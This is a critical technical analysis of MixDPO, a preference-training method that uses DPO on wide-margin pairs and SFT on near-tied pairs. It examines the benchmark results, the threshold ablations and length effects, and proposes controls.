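They first tested how DPO performs at different external margins. They divided UltraFeedback's pairs into three groups by the gap between the two responses' existing ratings, drew 5,000 pairs at random from each group, and trained Llama-3-8B on each set. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell as the margins shrank. The model also fitted the close pairs more slowly and separated their responses less.

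The groups had the same number of pairs but differed in their prompts and response quality. Exact ties may also explain much of the lowest group's poor result. If the groups were equal thirds of the dataset, its 7,387 ties would make up about 36% of that group.

Pang and colleagues separately tested DPO on ties alone, using 2,000 pairs whose responses had identical ratings, once with good responses and once with poor ones. The Llama model's length-controlled win rate fell from 3.7% after SFT to 2.7% with the good responses and 2.9% with the poor ones. Mistral's rose from 2.4% to 4.2% with the good responses and 3.3% with the poor ones. Neither model came close to its result with DPO on the full dataset.

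MixDPO sorts the pairs from the widest rating margin to the narrowest and applies one of two losses, depending on a threshold τ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixDPO}} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(d) & \text{if } m_{\text{ext}} \ge \tau \\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{T}\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,k} \mid x, y_{w,<k}) & \text{if } m_{\text{ext}} < \tau \end{cases}$$

The first line is DPO, and the second is SFT on the chosen response, which has *T* tokens. Pang and colleagues expect SFT to avoid likelihood displacement because it directly raises the probability of the chosen response.

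With τ at 0.5, MixDPO raised Llama's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.37% with DPO to 14.42%, and Mistral's from 5.14% to 7.67%. Both models' MT-Bench scores also rose. But on Arena-Hard, Llama fell from 20.4% to 16.6%, and Mistral barely changed at about 10%.

MixDPO raised the length-controlled win rate of an instruction-tuned Llama model from 19.5% to 29.5%. It also beat Gao and colleagues' Selective DPO, which discards difficult pairs, on this measure for every model tested.

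Part of the difference may come from the training setup. For the main comparison, Pang and colleagues tuned MixDPO's learning rate themselves but used DPO models released by another group. Answer length may also have contributed. They credit the SFT stage with limiting overly long answers, but MixDPO's raw win rate for Llama was 36.7%, 22 points above its length-controlled win rate. For DPO, the gap was 7 points.

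### What the imitation stage learns from

The second stage of MixDPO trains on the closest pairs with SFT, which ignores the rejected responses. The gain therefore shows at most that the chosen responses in these pairs were useful examples after DPO, not that the comparison between two close responses was informative.

The threshold matters even more for interpreting the result. All UltraFeedback pairs with a margin below 0.5 are exact ties, and so are the five smallest-margin examples that Pang and colleagues print. The best version of MixDPO therefore used only ties in its SFT stage, and every pair with a small but nonzero margin went through DPO.

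The table shows what happened to the Llama model's win rates when they changed that division.

| Training | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| MixDPO, τ = 0.5 (SFT on 7,387 pairs) | 14.42% | 36.65% |
| MixDPO, τ = 1 (SFT on 18,653 pairs) | 6.48% | 25.47% |
| MixDPO, τ = 1.5 (SFT on 30,653 pairs) | 3.80% | 2.61% |
| SFT on all chosen responses | 0.27% | 1.74% |

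Raising the threshold to 1 moves about 11,000 pairs with half-point margins from DPO to SFT, and the length-controlled win rate drops below that of ordinary DPO. Raising it to 1.5 moves another 12,000 pairs, with one-point margins, and removes nearly all the benefit of preference training. The model may have been learning something from the comparisons in those pairs that it lost when SFT replaced them. Alternatively, a longer SFT stage may do damage whichever pairs it uses, since SFT on all the chosen responses was worse than no further training.

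Another test by Pang and colleagues has the same ambiguity. To imitate rating errors, they swapped the closest 10% of pairs with the next-closest 10%. Most of the ties then went through DPO, and pairs with small non-zero margins mostly replaced them in the SFT stage. MixDPO's length-controlled win rate fell to 8.72%, which erased its advantage over DPO on this measure. They present the result as evidence of robustness because it is still comparable to the baselines.

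Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. One would run the SFT stage on the same number of chosen responses from clear pairs, to test whether the closest pairs are especially useful. The other would use the *rejected* responses from the tied pairs. If the ratings are right, those responses are just as good as the chosen ones, so the model should improve by the same amount.
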